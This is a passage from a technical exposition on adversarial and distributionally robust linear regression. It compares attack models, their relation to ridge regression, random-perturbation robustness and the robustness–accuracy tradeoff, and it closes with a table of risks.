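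Mehrabi and colleagues also vary the parameters one at a time, with a noise variance of 1 and risks not divided by the dimension. In one plot they vary the dimension, with a budget of 1, independent inputs, and a variance of 1/40 for each true coefficient. The dimension affects the frontier only through the length of θ₀. At this budget the most robust predictor is always the zero vector. If θ₀ has length 1, the frontier runs from (SR, AR) = (1, 4) to (2, 2).

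Another plot has ten inputs, with correlation ρᵏ between inputs k places apart. All the curves start at the same point because the risks of θ₀ do not depend on the correlation. As ρ rises from low to moderate values, both risks of the most robust predictor increase, then fall again at higher values. This pattern need not hold for every θ₀. As ρ approaches 1, the ten inputs become copies of one another and only the sum of their coefficients matters, and that sum can be large or small for coefficient vectors of the same length. In the last plot, a smaller budget shortens the frontier, as it does under the original attack.

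The same paper shows that the tradeoff disappears when a linear classifier separates two Gaussian classes with equal input variances and the attacker's changes to the input are limited in Euclidean distance. Solutions along the regression frontier differ only in the length of θ. Shrinking θ does not affect a classifier's predictions because they depend only on the sign of x·θ.

### Training against a distributional attacker

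Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the two attacks. For any order from 2 to infinity, they prove that the worst-case training loss is the largest value of

(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖)²

when the attacker divides a shared budget into amounts tᵢ for the individual examples. At order infinity each tᵢ can be as large as ε, which gives ordinary adversarial training. At order 2 the loss is (√(mean r²) + ε‖θ‖)².

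Orders between 2 and infinity give intermediate attacks. For normal residuals and a small budget, Hölder's inequality gives the constant in the cross term, which is 1 at order 2, 0.87 at order 4 and 0.80 at order infinity. Below order 2, the risk is infinite for every nonzero θ. At order 1, for example, the attacker can move a fraction h of the examples by ε/h without exceeding the budget. This adds roughly ε²‖θ‖²/h to the average squared error, which grows without limit as h shrinks.

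The order-2 loss has a closer connection to ridge regression than ordinary adversarial training has. If the fit is not exact, setting its derivative to zero gives

(1/n) Σ rᵢxᵢ = λθ̂, with λ = ε · √(mean r²)/‖θ̂‖

This is the condition for ridge regression with penalty λ, so every ridge solution with nonzero coefficients and residuals corresponds to some training budget. With σ = V = 1 and two examples per coefficient, a budget of 0.455 gives tuned ridge regression. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't get its standard risk quite as low.

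The order also affects which attack budgets let training fit the data exactly. Stefansson and colleagues prove that, across these orders, small budgets give the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly when there are more coefficients than examples, and large budgets give the zero vector. Under ordinary adversarial training, the hardest example to fit determines the largest budget that gives an exact fit, so this threshold slowly falls to zero as n and p grow. At order 2, an average over all examples determines the threshold, which tends to 0.775 for Gaussian data with σ = V = 1 and one example for every two coefficients. Exact fitting therefore disappears in the proportional limit only for attacks with a separate budget for each example.

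### Random perturbations

A much weaker requirement is that the model withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw perturbations at random from the ball of radius ε_test and ignore a fixed share of them, the most harmful ones. For each example, they take the largest error that the remaining perturbations cause, and then average these errors over examples.

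Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* restates a proven result for Gaussian regression. The extra error shrinks like 1/√p, but only if one ignores some perturbations.

The rate comes from the component of u along θ. For a random perturbation in high dimension, it is close to ε_test·z/√p, where z is a standard normal number. Ignoring the worst 1% of perturbations limits z to about 2.33, the 99th percentile of a normal distribution. To leading order, the risk is then

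SR + 2c · ε_test · (‖θ‖/√p) · √SR · 2.33/√p

For θ₀ with σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the attack adds about 0.06 to the error when p = 1,000 and 0.002 when p = 1,000,000. The worst-case attack adds 1.05 in both cases. (The lemma behind the published result has ε²‖θ‖² where its own proof arrives at 2ε‖θ‖, and it omits the absolute value of the residual. Neither slip changes the rate.)

Highly damaging perturbations still exist, but they occupy a tiny part of the ball. With p = 1,000, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ random perturbations have at least half the worst-case component along θ. Ignoring any fixed share of the ball therefore removes all of them once p is large enough. Ignoring them makes sense for random measurement error, but it offers no protection against an attacker who knows θ and can choose the perturbation.

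The result also depends on comparing perturbations of the same length. If each input coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation ε_test, the average error is SR + ε_test²‖θ‖²/p, the proxy risk that Dohmatob and Scetbon use. This error is lowest at k = 1/(1 + ε_test²), so a tradeoff returns. But at a budget of 0.5, the noise is about half as long as the input, which for p = 1,000 makes it about 32 times as long as the worst-case attack.

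### Where the tradeoff comes from

With noisy labels, both the original attack and the order-2 attack create a tradeoff, because shrinking θ₀ by a small amount weakens the attacker while barely increasing standard risk. When labels move with the input, or perturbations cannot change x·θ₀, the attacker cannot increase the error of θ₀, so shrinking it has no benefit.

The following values are for σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. The last two columns describe the most robust estimator possible with two examples per coefficient, derived by the same Bayesian argument used for the limited-data frontier.

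| Attack | AR of θ₀ | k*, unlimited data | Lowest AR, limited data | SR at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 0.52 | 1.95 | 1.71 |
| Distributional, order 2 | 2.25 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| At right angles to θ₀ | 1.00 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| Moving label | 1.00 | 1 | 2.13 | 1.41 |
| Random, worst 1% ignored, p = 1,000 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.47 | 1.42 |

Limited data raise the lowest adversarial risk under every definition of the attacker. Shrinking the coefficients of tuned ridge regression further lowers adversarial risk considerably for the first three attacks, barely changes it for random perturbations, and raises it when labels move. The moving-label attack creates no tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, but its lowest risk with limited data is the highest in the table because shrinking the coefficients doesn't protect the model against it.
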